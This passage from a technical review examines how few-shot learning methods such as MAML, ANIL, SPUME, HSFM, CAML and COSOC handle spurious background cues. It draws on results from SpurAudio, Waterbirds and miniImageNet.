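Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021), in *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?*, changed the tasks instead of the method. Each task was to imitate a random network whose early layers varied more between tasks than its last layer did. On a scale where 0 means no change in the features, MAML's encoder changed by 0.36 when it trained on 200 such tasks, compared with about 0.1 on miniImageNet. Raising the number of inner steps from 1 to 32 made little difference. How much MAML changes its encoder therefore depends on the meta-training tasks,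 and it changes little on a standard image benchmark.

### SpurAudio

SpurAudio tests most directly whether any of this affects shortcuts, because it reports matched and mismatched accuracy for MAML, ANIL and BOIL. Abu Ayoub and colleagues chose 38 classes of foreground sound, such as coughs, pigs and chainsaws, and mixed each with four kinds of background. Coughs, for example, come with wind, a vacuum cleaner, a thunderstorm or dripping water. The background is 8 decibels quieter than the foreground, or about 40% of its amplitude. The 8-decibel difference is close to the average earlier researchers measured in noisy everyday settings. Two annotators checked the mixtures for problems such as a background that drowned out the foreground, and the final dataset has 16,378 five-second clips.

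Meta-training uses mainly matched episodes. The eight test classes are new to the model but appear on familiar backgrounds. In a mismatched episode, some of the queries' replacement backgrounds also appear with other classes, so the change can both remove a helpful cue and add a misleading one. When Abu Ayoub and colleagues used queries with no background, accuracy was between the matched and mismatched results.

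The table gives percentage accuracy on 5-way episodes with a small four-layer encoder, averaged over three training runs. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Method | What adapts to the support set | Matched, 5-shot | Mismatched, 5-shot | Gap, 5-shot | Gap, 1-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | Encoder and head | 69.11 | 64.87 | 4.24 | −1.59 |
| BOIL | Encoder | 65.59 | 60.36 | 5.23 | 1.80 |
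| ANIL | Head | 65.15 | 59.75 | 5.40 | 1.86 |
| R2D2 | Head | 72.64 | 67.19 | 5.45 | 1.21 |
| LEO | Head, through a compressed code | 57.28 | 52.93 | 4.35 | 1.43 |
| Prototypical network | Class averages | 71.94 | 61.17 | 10.77 | 2.30 |
| Baseline++ | New head | 65.20 | 59.23 | 5.97 | 2.97 |
| Plain fine-tuning | New head | 75.79 | 63.14 | 12.65 | 6.67 |

MAML's one-shot gap is negative because it did slightly better when the backgrounds were mismatched. This is probably noise, since even a model that ignored the background completely would have a gap of zero, and MAML's one-shot accuracy varied between runs by 2.4 points in matched episodes and 1.5 in mismatched ones.

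### Does adapting the encoder suppress the background?

Abu Ayoub and colleagues argue that MAML and BOIL reduce the influence of the background by adapting their features to the support set, whereas ANIL and R2D2 keep any shortcuts in their frozen encoders. MAML does have the smallest five-shot gap in the table, but the evidence for this explanation is weak.

MAML's gap is only 1.16 points smaller than ANIL's. The four accuracies used to calculate this difference have spreads of 0.3 to 1.3 points across runs. If the accuracies vary independently, the difference has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The spreads also don't account for the choice of classes. All the tests use the same eight, and the result might differ with other sounds.

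BOIL is a better test of the explanation than MAML because it can learn from the support set only by changing its encoder. Yet its gap is almost the same as that of ANIL and R2D2. LEO, which adapts only the head, has nearly the same gap as MAML, although its low accuracy limits how far it can drop. R2D2 is also more accurate than MAML in both kinds of episode despite its frozen encoder, so it is the better choice here for accuracy under mismatched backgrounds.

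The much larger gaps of prototypical networks and plain fine-tuning are harder to explain by chance. But ANIL also avoids such large gaps, so adapting the encoder cannot be the main reason MAML avoids them.

It is also unclear how MAML could have learned to suppress the background. Its training episodes were mainly matched, so the outer loop rewarded using the background, and a matched support set gives the inner loop no evidence against doing so. A direct test would be to freeze the encoder of a trained MAML model during adaptation, as Raghu and colleagues did, and measure the gap again. Abu Ayoub and colleagues do not report this test.

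Some experiments paired the encoder from one method with the head and adaptation procedure from another. MAML's procedure worked about as well with ANIL's encoder as with its own, and ANIL's head did well on MAML's encoder even though that encoder could no longer adapt. This fits Raghu and colleagues' finding that MAML and ANIL learn similar features. However, such swaps are a poor test of adaptation because each encoder was trained to suit its own head. For example, BOIL's encoder does badly under a fixed head because it cannot separate the classes until it adapts.

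The discussion of the swaps is inconsistent in places. It says that Baseline++'s encoder severely harms the plain fine-tuning head, but later that it consistently improves simpler methods. With the deeper ResNet-12, the five-shot gap rises from 5.40 to 9.40 points for ANIL and from 5.45 to 13.38 for R2D2, and barely changes for prototypical networks, from 10.77 to 10.45, although the discussion concludes that ResNet-12 largely removes the problem. The ResNet-12 results omit MAML and BOIL, so they don't show whether adapting a deeper encoder would have prevented the increase.

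Even a clear advantage for MAML on sounds might not carry over to photographs. A siren overlaps a cough in time and often in frequency, so the two add together in the encoder's input. In a photograph, however, a bird hides the branch behind it, and many patches contain only one or the other. MAML also scores higher than ANIL on MetaCoCo's photographs, but those results do not separate matched from mismatched episodes.

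Comparing local features may also help with sounds. DN4, which matches many small parts of a clip instead of one vector for the whole clip, had the highest mismatched accuracy with all three convolutional encoders. Its five-shot gap was 7.94 points with the small encoder, 5.72 with ResNet-12 and 3.46 with the deeper ResNet-18.

### The length and direction of the features

Abu Ayoub and colleagues also examined whether the geometry of the features could explain the gap. They compared the output vectors for clean foreground sounds with those for sounds mixed with a background, using 15 small encoders, each trained by a different method. Adding a background shortened the average vector by between 19% and 36%. For MAML, the length fell from 80.3 to 57.5. The direction hardly changed; the cosine similarity to the average vector for clean sounds of the same class fell by at most 0.025.

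From this they conclude that the encoder represents the foreground by direction and the background mainly by length. A prototypical network would then suffer because it uses Euclidean distance, which depends on both. For a query *q* and a prototype *p* at an angle θ,

$$\|q-p\|^2 = \|q\|^2 + \|p\|^2 - 2\,\|q\|\,\|p\|\cos\theta$$

Suppose a query has a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the prototype for coughs, which has length 80, and 0.90 with the prototype for pigs, which has length 50. If the query has length 80, its squared distances to the two prototypes are 896 and 1,700, and the model correctly chooses "cough". If a background shortens the query to 60 without changing its direction, the squared distances become 1,072 and 700, and the model chooses "pig". A head that compares only directions would choose "cough" both times.

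This can happen only if the prototypes differ in length. The term ‖q‖² is the same for every class, so if all prototypes had the same length, the nearest would always have the highest cosine similarity, however short the query was. Shortening is also not a shortcut in itself, because it affects all the support clips and queries, which contain backgrounds in both matched and mismatched episodes. Wind would have to affect the features differently from a vacuum cleaner to create a gap between the two kinds of episode, and comparing clean with mixed sounds does not measure that difference.

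The small changes in direction may matter more than they seem. Features from these networks are often non-negative, so even different classes can have a high cosine similarity. A fall of 0.02 could therefore be a large part of the difference between two classes. Abu Ayoub and colleagues do not compare this fall with the similarity between classes.

A more practical test is to use a classification head that ignores the length of the feature vector, as Baseline++ does by using cosine similarity. With the small encoder, its gap is less than half that of plain fine-tuning (5.97 points against 12.65), but with ResNet-12 its gap is slightly larger (11.21 against 10.84). Abu Ayoub and colleagues accept that in deeper encoders the background also affects the vector's direction, so ignoring length is not enough. However, they measured length and direction only in the small encoder.

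### Large pretrained encoders

The small encoders learned from SpurAudio alone, so their reliance on background might be due to a lack of data or capacity. Abu Ayoub and colleagues therefore tested large encoders that other groups had trained on much more audio. The largest belongs to Qwen2-Audio, a seven-billion-parameter language model that accepts sound. The encoders stayed frozen, and only the heads differed. The table gives the five-shot accuracy gaps in percentage points.

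| Method | CLAP | AudioMAE | AST | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 8.32 | 13.03 | 8.46 | 9.73 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 8.47 | 12.15 | 7.64 | 9.35 |
| Baseline++ | 8.71 | 12.24 | 9.14 | 10.39 |
| DN4 | 9.05 | 12.65 | 8.14 | 9.69 |
| BPA | 9.49 | 10.09 | 11.77 | 12.30 |
| Proto-LP | 1.75 | 2.40 | 2.56 | 1.49 |

A large encoder makes few-shot models much more accurate but not much less sensitive to background. With CLAP, a prototypical network scores 95.30% in matched episodes and 86.98% in mismatched ones, compared with 71.94% and 61.17% with the small encoder. CLAP is clearly the better choice for classifying sounds over unfamiliar backgrounds, but mismatched backgrounds still nearly triple the network's error rate, from 4.7% to 13.0%. These results may overstate the large encoders' performance, because their training data included the kinds of sound in SpurAudio's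 test classes.

Proto-LP is the exception. It classifies all the queries in an episode together, linking similar clips in a graph and spreading labels from the support set along the links. A cough over a siren may be far from the coughs in the support set but close to another query that is easier to recognise as a cough. The label can then reach the harder clip through the easier one.

Abu Ayoub and colleagues attribute Proto-LP's small gaps to the fact that it ignores length. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because Baseline++ also ignores length and its gaps are all within a point of those of prototypical networks. Proto-LP's use of the whole query set is a more plausible reason, but it is not enough by itself, because BPA does the same and with three of the four encoders has a larger gap than a prototypical network.

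Proto-LP also needs an encoder that already groups the classes well. With BEATs, another pretrained audio encoder, its five-shot gap is 6.76 points, about half that of a prototypical network. With Wav2Vec 2.0, on which every method scores only about 50% in matched episodes, the gap is 11.14 points, only slightly smaller than the prototypical network's 11.64. Every SpurAudio episode also supplies 50 queries, ten from each class, so a user who has to classify one recording at a time could not use the method in this way.

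Since all the large encoders stayed frozen, these results do not show what would happen if MAML or BOIL adapted one of them.

### Which layers hold the shortcut

In SpurAudio, the background affects the features from the earliest layers, so the shortcut is not confined to the head, where refitting for each episode might remove it. Abu Ayoub and colleagues fitted heads to the first layer of the small encoder and to the first block of ResNet-12, and these heads already had five-shot gaps of about 5 to 8 points. The cue is therefore available early, but this does not show that training put it there, because they did not test an untrained encoder.

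In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) directly measured the effect of training in ordinary image classification. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, involves telling waterbirds from landbirds. The backgrounds are random in the clean version, but match the type of bird in nearly every image in the skewed version. They trained networks in which some layers learned from clean data and the rest from skewed data, then tested them all on clean images.

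Let e(C, S) be the test error when the early layers learn from clean data and the later ones from skewed data, and define the other combinations in the same way. The early layers' shares of the damage are

$$\text{encoding} = \frac{e(S,S)-e(C,S)}{e(S,S)-e(C,C)}, \qquad \text{forgetting} = \frac{e(S,C)-e(C,C)}{e(S,S)-e(C,C)}$$

*Encoding* is the part of the damage that disappears when the early layers learn from clean data and the later layers from skewed data. *Forgetting* is the part that remains when the two kinds of data are swapped.

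The shortcut depended on more than one block of layers. Earlier layers did most of the encoding, while the last layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting across the main comparisons. On Waterbirds, the last layer added less than 1% to the encoding. For ResNet-18, the reported shares imply the following errors when the split falls just before the head.

| Encoder learns from | Head learns from | Error on clean test images |
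|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Clean data | 2.1% |
| Clean data | Skewed data | about 2% |
| Skewed data | Clean data | about 7.5% |
| Skewed data | Skewed data | 18.2% |

A few-shot head often learns from skewed data, because a small support set can easily pair each class with one background. On Waterbirds, a head trained on skewed data did almost no harm on a clean encoder but made nine times as many errors on a skewed one. Adapting only the head can therefore be safe if the encoder's training has broken the link between class and background. Waterbirds is an imperfect comparison, because its skewed data contained thousands of images and a few exceptions to the pairing, whereas a small support set may contain no exceptions.

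The results do not support a general rule about which layers to adapt. In CelebA's face photographs, where the cue was a correlation between gender and hair colour, models encoded the cue in later layers than they did a small watermark. Tsoy and Konstantinov also found that the effects of freezing layers or changing their learning rates depended on where the shortcut was. They conclude that such remedies should be specific to the dataset and architecture.

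Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, are more optimistic about changing only the head. They trained a network on Waterbirds images in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 73.8%, and rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. When the background always matched the bird in training, the same change raised accuracy from 38.4% to 94%. The encoder had learned to represent the birds well, but the head gave too much weight to the background. Retraining only the head on a small balanced set, in which the background no longer predicted the bird, greatly improved accuracy on the rare combinations.

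This agrees with the table above, where a clean head removes about two-thirds of the damage from a skewed encoder. However, the improvement requires balanced data, which a support set with every bird on a branch does not provide.

The head can still be made to rely less on a dominant cue. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) address the reliance on large features that Puli and colleagues found in linear classifiers. They *whiten* the frozen encoder's features before fitting the head, which removes the correlations between them and gives every direction the same variance. In a similar synthetic test with 1,000 examples, the spurious feature was five times as large as the real one and agreed with the label 90% of the time. Whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy as long as there were fewer noise features than examples.

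Whitening would probably achieve less in a few-shot episode. In the shape and colour example, it would make the two amplitudes equal, so the margin on a query with the colour reversed, a_s² − a_c², would be zero and the classifier would favour neither feature. The synthetic data contained exceptions that showed which feature was more reliable, but a support set in which shape and colour always agree has no such exceptions. Twenty-five support images are also too few to estimate how hundreds of features vary, so the estimate would have to come from the base classes.

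The missing exceptions can come from outside the support set. *HSFM* (2026) keeps the encoder frozen and adapts only the head in the inner loop. The outer loop tests the adapted head on validation images that the model currently gets wrong or that are hard for it to classify, then adjusts the support features so that a head fitted to them does better on those images.

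## Training on episodes that break the correlation

The query sets used in meta-training can also include examples that break the correlation. If every bird in the support set is on a branch but half of those in the query set are on grass, an initialization that leads the inner loop to rely on the branch will have a high query loss, so the outer loop moves away from it. In the shape and colour example, the best colour amplitude falls to zero once only half of the queries keep the pairing.

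Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, use an approximation that shows the effect for any network. For one small inner step,

$$L_{\text{query}}\left(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_{\text{support}}(\theta)\right) \approx L_{\text{query}}(\theta) - \alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{support}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{query}}(\theta)$$

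The last term lowers the total when the same parameter change would reduce both the support loss and the query loss. Representing the branch more strongly reduces both when the queries are matched, but with reversed queries it reduces the support loss and raises the query loss, so the term penalizes parameters that represent the branch.

### The procedure

Applied to MAML, one round of such training goes as follows.

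1. Draw N base classes and give each its own cue, such as a branch for birds and grass for squirrels.
2. Fill the support set with K images per class that have their own class's cue.
3. Fill the query set so that, within each class, every one of the N cues appears in the same number of images.
4. Run MAML's usual inner loop on the support set and its outer loop on the query set.
5. Repeat with new classes and new cues.

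This method differs from ordinary MAML only in how it chooses images. It requires a cue label for every training image, or a way to infer one, and enough images that break the pairing. The adapted model needs no cue labels at test time. FewSTAB, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, selects images for testing in a similar way.

Step 3 balances the cue across the queries so that it gives no information about the class. If the cue were always reversed, it would still predict the class. A flexible model could learn that an animal on a branch belongs to whichever class had no branches in the support set. That rule would work in every training episode but fail in every matched episode.

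Three recent methods use versions of this idea, but they train classifiers whose classes stay the same from training to testing. Their usual measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy on any group. A group is a combination of class and cue, such as waterbirds on land. The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A model that used only the background would classify 95% of these images correctly, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

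### Cue labels from captions

The team behind FewSTAB also developed a training method, SPUME. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers*, again take nouns and adjectives from captions as the possible cues. They then score how much the current model relies on each one. Let J₁ be the model's accuracy on training images of a class that have the attribute, and J₀ its accuracy on those that lack it. The score is

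$$\gamma = \tanh\left|\log\frac{J_1}{J_0}\right|$$

Accuracies of 90% and 60% give a score of 0.38, and equal accuracies give 0. For each class, SPUME draws two attributes, favouring those with high scores. It puts ten images with only the first attribute in the support set and ten with only the second in the query set.

The inner loop averages the support features of each class, as a prototypical network does, and compares query images with these averages by direction, without gradient steps. The outer loop updates the encoder to lower the query loss. SPUME recalculates the scores in every epoch, so the episodes change with the cues the model currently relies on.

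On Waterbirds, SPUME raised worst-group accuracy to about 86%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 81.0% for the best competing method.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.4 |
| Ordinary training, comparing directions | 75.5 |
| SPUME with random episodes | 78.7 |
| SPUME with the same score for every attribute | 85.1 |
| SPUME | 85.7 |

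Almost half of the improvement comes from comparing directions, which is unrelated to episodes. Random episodes add about three points, mismatched ones add six more, and the scores make hardly any difference. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender, SPUME reached 86.0%, compared with 45.7% for ordinary training and 78.0% for the best competitor.

SPUME's episodes are milder than those of the procedure above because SPUME draws the attributes for each class separately. In one Waterbirds episode that Zheng and colleagues show, the support landbirds have the attribute "horse" and the support waterbirds have "grass field", so both classes appear on land. The query landbirds are by the ocean and the query waterbirds are with groups of people. The backgrounds change between support and query, but the support set never paired land with just one class. Giving each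 query image another class's cue might therefore have a larger effect, as it did in FewSTAB's tests.

### Exceptions from validation images

*HSFM* (March 2026) does not need captions. It selects the validation images of each class with the highest loss, on the assumption that many of them break the pairing. The inner loop usually takes 10 or 15 steps on the head, and the outer loop then adjusts the support features *H* to lower the loss on these images:

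$$H \leftarrow H - \eta\,\nabla_H L_{\text{hard}}$$

The researchers used an image generator to turn the altered features back into pictures, which showed that the outer loop had moved waterbirds on water towards waterbirds on land. In effect, it had added the missing exceptions to the support set. MAML would instead change the starting parameters to find ones that work without those exceptions.

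The next table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Last-layer retraining, the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, refits the head on balanced data. Each Dominoes image pairs a car or truck with a digit that serves as the cue. The MetaShift test images show cats and dogs in places that do not occur in the training images.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last-layer retraining | Best other method | HSFM |
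|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 | 93.1 |
| CelebA | 30.6 | 88.3 | 89.3 | 89.2 |
| Dominoes | 78.6 | 90.0 | 89.2 | 90.4 |
| MetaShift | 64.1 | 72.8 | 81.2 | 77.2 |

HSFM does far better than ordinary training, but it beats last-layer retraining by less than a point on three of the four datasets. Its practical advantage is that it uses the validation images' group labels only to choose settings, while last-layer retraining also uses them to fit the head.

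The validation images still contain a lot of information about the cue. In the Waterbirds validation set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so the correlation has already been broken by hand. CelebA is a harder test of selection by loss because only 182 of its 3,056 blond validation faces are men.

HSFM's 93.1% and SPUME's 85.7% are not comparable because the two papers tested methods under different conditions. Last-layer retraining scores 92.3% on Waterbirds in HSFM's comparison but only 77.4% in SPUME's, where no method could use group labels. That 15-point difference is larger than most differences between competing methods.

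### Exceptions from newly labelled images

Chew and Wang's method, CAML (May 2026), obtains exceptions through active learning, in which an algorithm chooses unlabelled images for a person to label. It starts with 4,500 labelled images and adds five batches of 100. Let L₀ be the loss on the initial images and ℓᵢ the loss on batch *i*. After *n* batches, the model minimises

$$L_n(\theta) = L_0(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i\left(\theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{i-1}(\theta)\right)$$

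The inner loop takes one step on the objective from the previous round, and the outer loop lowers the updated model's loss on the new batch. Like first-order MAML, CAML leaves out second derivatives.

Nobody labels the cues. The selection rules favour images that the model is unsure about or that differ from those already labelled. Between 30% and 54% of the images chosen by three such rules broke the pairing, compared with 3.6% of randomly chosen images.

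Chew and Wang report accuracy across all images that break the pairing. Unlike worst-group accuracy, this measure can hide a bad result on one group behind a good result on another. Their baseline adds the new images to the training set. With a selection rule called BADGE, accuracy on Waterbirds was 39.1% for the baseline and 69.0% for CAML. With another rule, CoreSet, accuracy on Dominoes was 41.0% for the baseline and 68.8% for CAML.

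Some of this gain may come from weighting. Each term in Lₙ is an average, so a batch of 100 images counts as much as the initial 4,500, and each new image has 45 times the weight of an initial one. The baseline weights all images equally. A model trained with CAML's weighting of images but no inner step would separate the effect of the weighting from that of the inner step, but Chew and Wang compare CAML only with the baseline.

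Weighting probably explains only part of the improvement. Randomly chosen batches contain about as few exceptions as the initial images, so extra weight should not help much. Yet with random batches, CAML improved on the baseline by 14 points on Waterbirds, though by only 3.7 points on Dominoes.

### Do the benefits extend to novel classes?

The results for SPUME, HSFM and CAML do not show robustness on novel classes. While a bird classifier can learn once that water is a poor guide to the type of bird, a few-shot model has to avoid relying on whatever background accompanies a class it has never seen.

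Harutyunyan and colleagues come closest to testing this, using their transformer that learns from labelled examples without gradient steps. They first trained it only on Waterbirds, with balanced backgrounds in the queries. On the version with a strengthened background signal, worst-group accuracy with 16 labelled examples was 75.9% after this training and 46.2% after training on matched queries. With 512 examples, the figures were 90.2% and 77.5%.

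However, the transformer had learned to ignore only one cue. When trained on the original Waterbirds features and tested with the strengthened signal, it classified all the common combinations correctly and all the rare ones wrongly.

They then trained on many pairs of classes from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, using 191 categories for training and 48 for testing. To create cues, they copied up to 199 of an image's 768 features from images of the other class. In each episode, 10% of the labelled examples and half of the queries had copied features. The next table gives accuracy on the rare combinations for pairs of novel classes.

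| Training queries | 32 labelled examples (%) | 400 labelled examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 96.2 | 98.2 |
| Balanced | 96.6 | 98.6 |

Balanced queries helped by less than half a point, because there was little room for improvement. The experiment also provides little evidence about one-shot and five-shot learning, because the labelled examples contained no copied features when there were fewer than ten per class.

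The best version, which also received cue labels for the labelled examples, transferred well from iNaturalist to the original Waterbirds task. With 256 examples, its worst-group accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 88.1% for an ordinary classifier trained on the same examples. With the strengthened background, it scored 2.3% and the ordinary classifier 65.4%, so training on one kind of artificial cue did not protect it against a much stronger cue of another kind.

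*Bridging Few-Shot Learning and Adaptation* (Bennequin, 2021) also trains few-shot models on episodes whose support and query sets differ, and tests them on novel classes. But the difference, such as a change in noise or contrast, applies to the whole set. No class has its own cue, so the model has no link between class and cue to unlearn.

No published experiment appears to have trained MAML on deliberately mismatched episodes and measured its accuracy gap on novel classes. Zhang and colleagues draw MetaCoCo's training episodes at random, and Abu Ayoub and colleagues train mainly on matched episodes. SpurAudio would be convenient for such an experiment because each class of sound already comes with four kinds of background.

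### Unknown cues and scarce exceptions

Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that cue labels are generally necessary to distinguish a spurious feature from a defining one when all the data come from one source. Captions can supply these labels only for properties that appear in the captioning model's output. Zheng and colleagues warn that captioning models may perform poorly in specialised fields where, for example, a slight change in an object's orientation matters.

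A wrong cue label can also do harm. If the program treats "beak" as a cue for birds, it will put images with visible beaks in the support set and choose query images whose captions lack the word. Training would then make the encoder less likely to represent beaks. HSFM has a similar weakness, because blurred or mislabelled validation images can have a high loss, and correcting for them would not make the head more robust.

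Even when the cue is known, the training data may contain few exceptions. If each Waterbirds episode needed five waterbirds on land in its query set, each of the 56 available photographs would appear in about one episode in eleven. Over thousands of episodes, the network could memorise these birds and still use the background for all the others. Chew and Wang describe the same danger in ordinary training. They found that CAML's advantage grew with the proportion of exceptions in each batch and with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights that makes memorisation harder.

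### One cue in place of another

Removing one cue can lead a model to rely on another. After training with SPUME on CelebA, the scores of most strong cues fell, but some attributes that started with low scores ended with high ones. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of research on language models, also cites evidence that reducing one shortcut increases dependence on others.

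Adding texture to the shape and colour example shows how this can make a model less accurate. Suppose colour and texture each keep their pairing in 90% of queries, independently. The query loss is then lowest when both squared amplitudes are about 1.73. If only one cue is reversed, the other cancels it and shape decides the answer, so the model is wrong only on the 1% of queries that reverse both.

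If new training episodes balance colour but leave texture unchanged, the best squared amplitude falls to zero for colour and is 1.57 for texture. Nothing cancels a reversed texture any more, so the model gets every query with a reversed texture wrong, which is 10% of all queries. SPUME reduces this risk by drawing different cues for each episode, but only for cues that the captions mention.

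## Separating the object from its background, and causal adjustment

Training on mismatched episodes requires images that break the link between class and cue. If the cue is the background, an alternative is to remove the background, which requires neither such images nor cue labels. However, it is hard to locate the object in each of thousands of photographs without drawing boxes by hand.

### How COSOC finds the object

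Luo and colleagues designed COSOC after their experiment with hand-cropped images. COSOC assumes that photographs of the same class share the object, while their backgrounds vary. The first half of the method, COS, prepares the base-class images before the main training.

1. Train an encoder on the base classes with Exemplar, the contrastive method that did well on cropped objects.
2. Crop each image at random 30 times and compute a feature vector for each crop, scaled to length 1.
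3. Group the crops of each class with k-means, an algorithm that sorts vectors into clusters around central points.
4. Discard every cluster that has crops from fewer than half of the class's images.
5. Score each crop by its distance to the nearest remaining centre. If *v* is the crop's feature vector, the z_j are the centres and η is the largest such distance in the class, the score is

$$s = 1 - \frac{\min_j \|v - z_j\|}{\eta}$$

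6. Keep the three crops of each image with the highest scores.

During training, the model receives the original image with probability 1 − s_max, where s_max is the highest score among the image's three crops. Otherwise it receives one of the crops, chosen in proportion to their scores. With scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, for example, it receives the original 20% of the time and the crops 32%, 28% and 20% of the time. When COS locates the object with lower confidence, the model receives the whole image more often.

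The second half, SOC, works at test time and crops each image seven times. For each class, it looks for a vector ω₁ that closely matches one crop from every support image:

$$\omega_1 = \arg\max_{\omega} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_n \cos(\omega, v_{k,n})$$

Here v_{k,n} is the feature vector of the *n*th crop of support image *k*. SOC then removes the best-matching crop of each image and repeats the search. This yields seven vectors per class, the first of which represents what the support images have most clearly in common.

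To classify a query image, SOC compares its crops with these vectors. It multiplies each similarity to the *j*th vector by α^(j−1), takes the pair with the highest result, removes it and repeats. If the successive pairs have weighted similarities s₁, s₂ and so on, the class's score is the sum of β^(n−1)sₙ. Both α and β are 0.8, so the first matches count most. In a one-shot episode, each class has only one support image, so SOC uses that image's seven crops directly.

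### What each half contributes

The next table gives the percentage accuracy of a cosine classifier on 5-way miniImageNet. It includes figures from the *Appendix for Rectifying the Shortcut Learning of Background for Few-Shot Learning*, which shows how much a model gains just from averaging the features of seven crops.

| Training images | Test procedure | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Whole image | 62.67 | 80.22 |
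| Original | Average of seven crops | 64.41 | 82.74 |
| Original | SOC | 64.41 | 81.54 |
| COS | Whole image | 65.05 | 81.16 |
| COS | Average of seven crops | 67.23 | 82.79 |
| COS | SOC | 69.28 | 85.16 |
| COS | Average of seven crops, objects cropped by hand | 72.71 | 87.43 |

COSOC improves five-shot accuracy by almost five points, but about half of that comes from averaging crops, which doesn't specifically target backgrounds. When the baseline also averages crops, COS training adds 2.8 points with one shot and almost nothing with five. SOC then adds at least two points in both settings. SOC needs the COS-trained encoder, because with an ordinarily trained one it does worse than simple averaging on five-shot episodes. Its search for shared content probably works only if the encoder represents objects clearly enough to match them.

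The last row shows that, with five shots, SOC closes only about half of the gap between averaging random crops and cropping the objects by hand.

Luo and colleagues also tried three older algorithms that pick out the most eye-catching region of an image. At test time, none of them improved on averaging random crops. Such algorithms can choose the wrong object, such as the man in a photograph of a man walking a dog. COSOC avoids this mistake if the other photographs of dogs don't include people.

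### When the support images share a background

By the same reasoning, COSOC should fail when every support bird is on a branch, because the support images then also have the branch in common. Suppose SOC takes just two crops per image, one of the animal and one of its surroundings, and the query shows a bird on grass. Suppose also that the query bird has a similarity of 0.8 to the support birds and 0.5 to the support squirrels.

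| Support images | Similarity of the query's grass to the birds' and squirrels' surroundings | Score for "bird" | Score for "squirrel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every animal in a different place | 0.4 and 0.4 | 1.06 | 0.76 |
| Birds on branches, squirrels on lawns | 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.12 |

SOC classifies the bird correctly in the first case and as a squirrel in the second. The calculation favours SOC by assuming that it ranks the animals ahead of their surroundings. If the five lawns look more alike than the five squirrels do, SOC ranks the lawn first, and the error grows to 0.88 against 1.22. SOC does not search for shared content in one-shot episodes, so the support set gives it no basis for choosing which crops to rely on.

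COS has a similar weakness in meta-training. It discards a cluster of branches if fewer than half of the bird photographs contribute to it. If 60% do, COS keeps the cluster and treats crops of branches as likely birds. The threshold removes weaker background cues but can keep the strongest. Luo and colleagues evaluated COSOC on random episodes, so its accuracy gap between matched and mismatched backgrounds is unknown. They did not combine COS with MAML, although COS only changes the training images and could be used with any few-shot method.

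A more direct remedy is to paste objects onto other backgrounds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) presents AutoBackSwap, an augmentation method that does this for ordinary classifiers. In a few-shot episode, swapping the backgrounds of the bird and the squirrel would create the exceptions that the support set lacks. Swapping requires an accurate mask of each object. AutoBackSwap also assumes that the foreground determines the class and that the spurious cue is in the background, so it would not remove a cue that belongs to the object, such as the colour of a vase.

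### Guidance from edges

The edge-based method of Padmanabhan and colleagues, LSFSL, is aimed at colour and texture. Alongside the ordinary image network, it trains an edge network on the output of a Sobel filter, which measures how sharply brightness or colour changes at each point. Let z_R and z_E be the features of the image and edge networks, p_R and p_E their predicted class probabilities, and sg(·) an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant. The loss is

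$$\begin{aligned} L ={}& \text{CE}_R + \text{CE}_E + \gamma_r\|z_R-\text{sg}(z_E)\|^2 + \gamma_s\|\text{sg}(z_R)-z_E\|^2 \\ &+ \lambda_r\,\text{KL}(p_R\,\|\,\text{sg}(p_E)) + \lambda_s\,\text{KL}(\text{sg}(p_R)\,\|\,p_E) \end{aligned}$$

CE is the usual classification loss, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The terms with γ_r and λ_r pull the image network towards the edge network, and those with γ_s and λ_s do the reverse. Only the image network runs at test time.

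On ordinary miniImageNet, LSFSL raised accuracy from 62.02% to 64.67% with one shot and from 79.64% to 81.79% with five. Some of this gain cannot come from shape. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested each of the four alignment terms separately, and each scored at least 80.72% with five shots. But two of the terms change only the edge network, so with either of those alone, the image network should have done no better than the baseline. About half of the five-shot gain may therefore reflect chance or some difference in how they trained the models.

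The tests with tinted images are more convincing because the gains there can be much larger. LSFSL gained ten points when only the support images were tinted, which is hard to explain in the same way. When only the base classes were tinted, however, the five-shot score rose only from 66.02% to 66.34%.

The form of the loss may explain this. If each base class has its own tint, the image network can identify the class from the tint while the edge network identifies it from the outline. Their predictions then agree, so the KL terms do not discourage the image network from using the tint. The feature terms are stricter, but they compete with a classification loss that rewards using the tint. Edges also do not protect against a background with a distinctive outline, such as a branch. Padmanabhan and colleagues applied LSFSL to plain pretraining and prototypical networks but not to MAML.

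### Separate parts for object and background

Bhatt, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Effect of Incidental Correlations on Part-based Learning*, build the separation of object from background into the network. Their model, DPViT, is a vision transformer, which divides an image into small patches. It also learns 64 "part" vectors, 40 reserved for objects and 24 for backgrounds, and compares each with every patch to map where that part occurs in the image.

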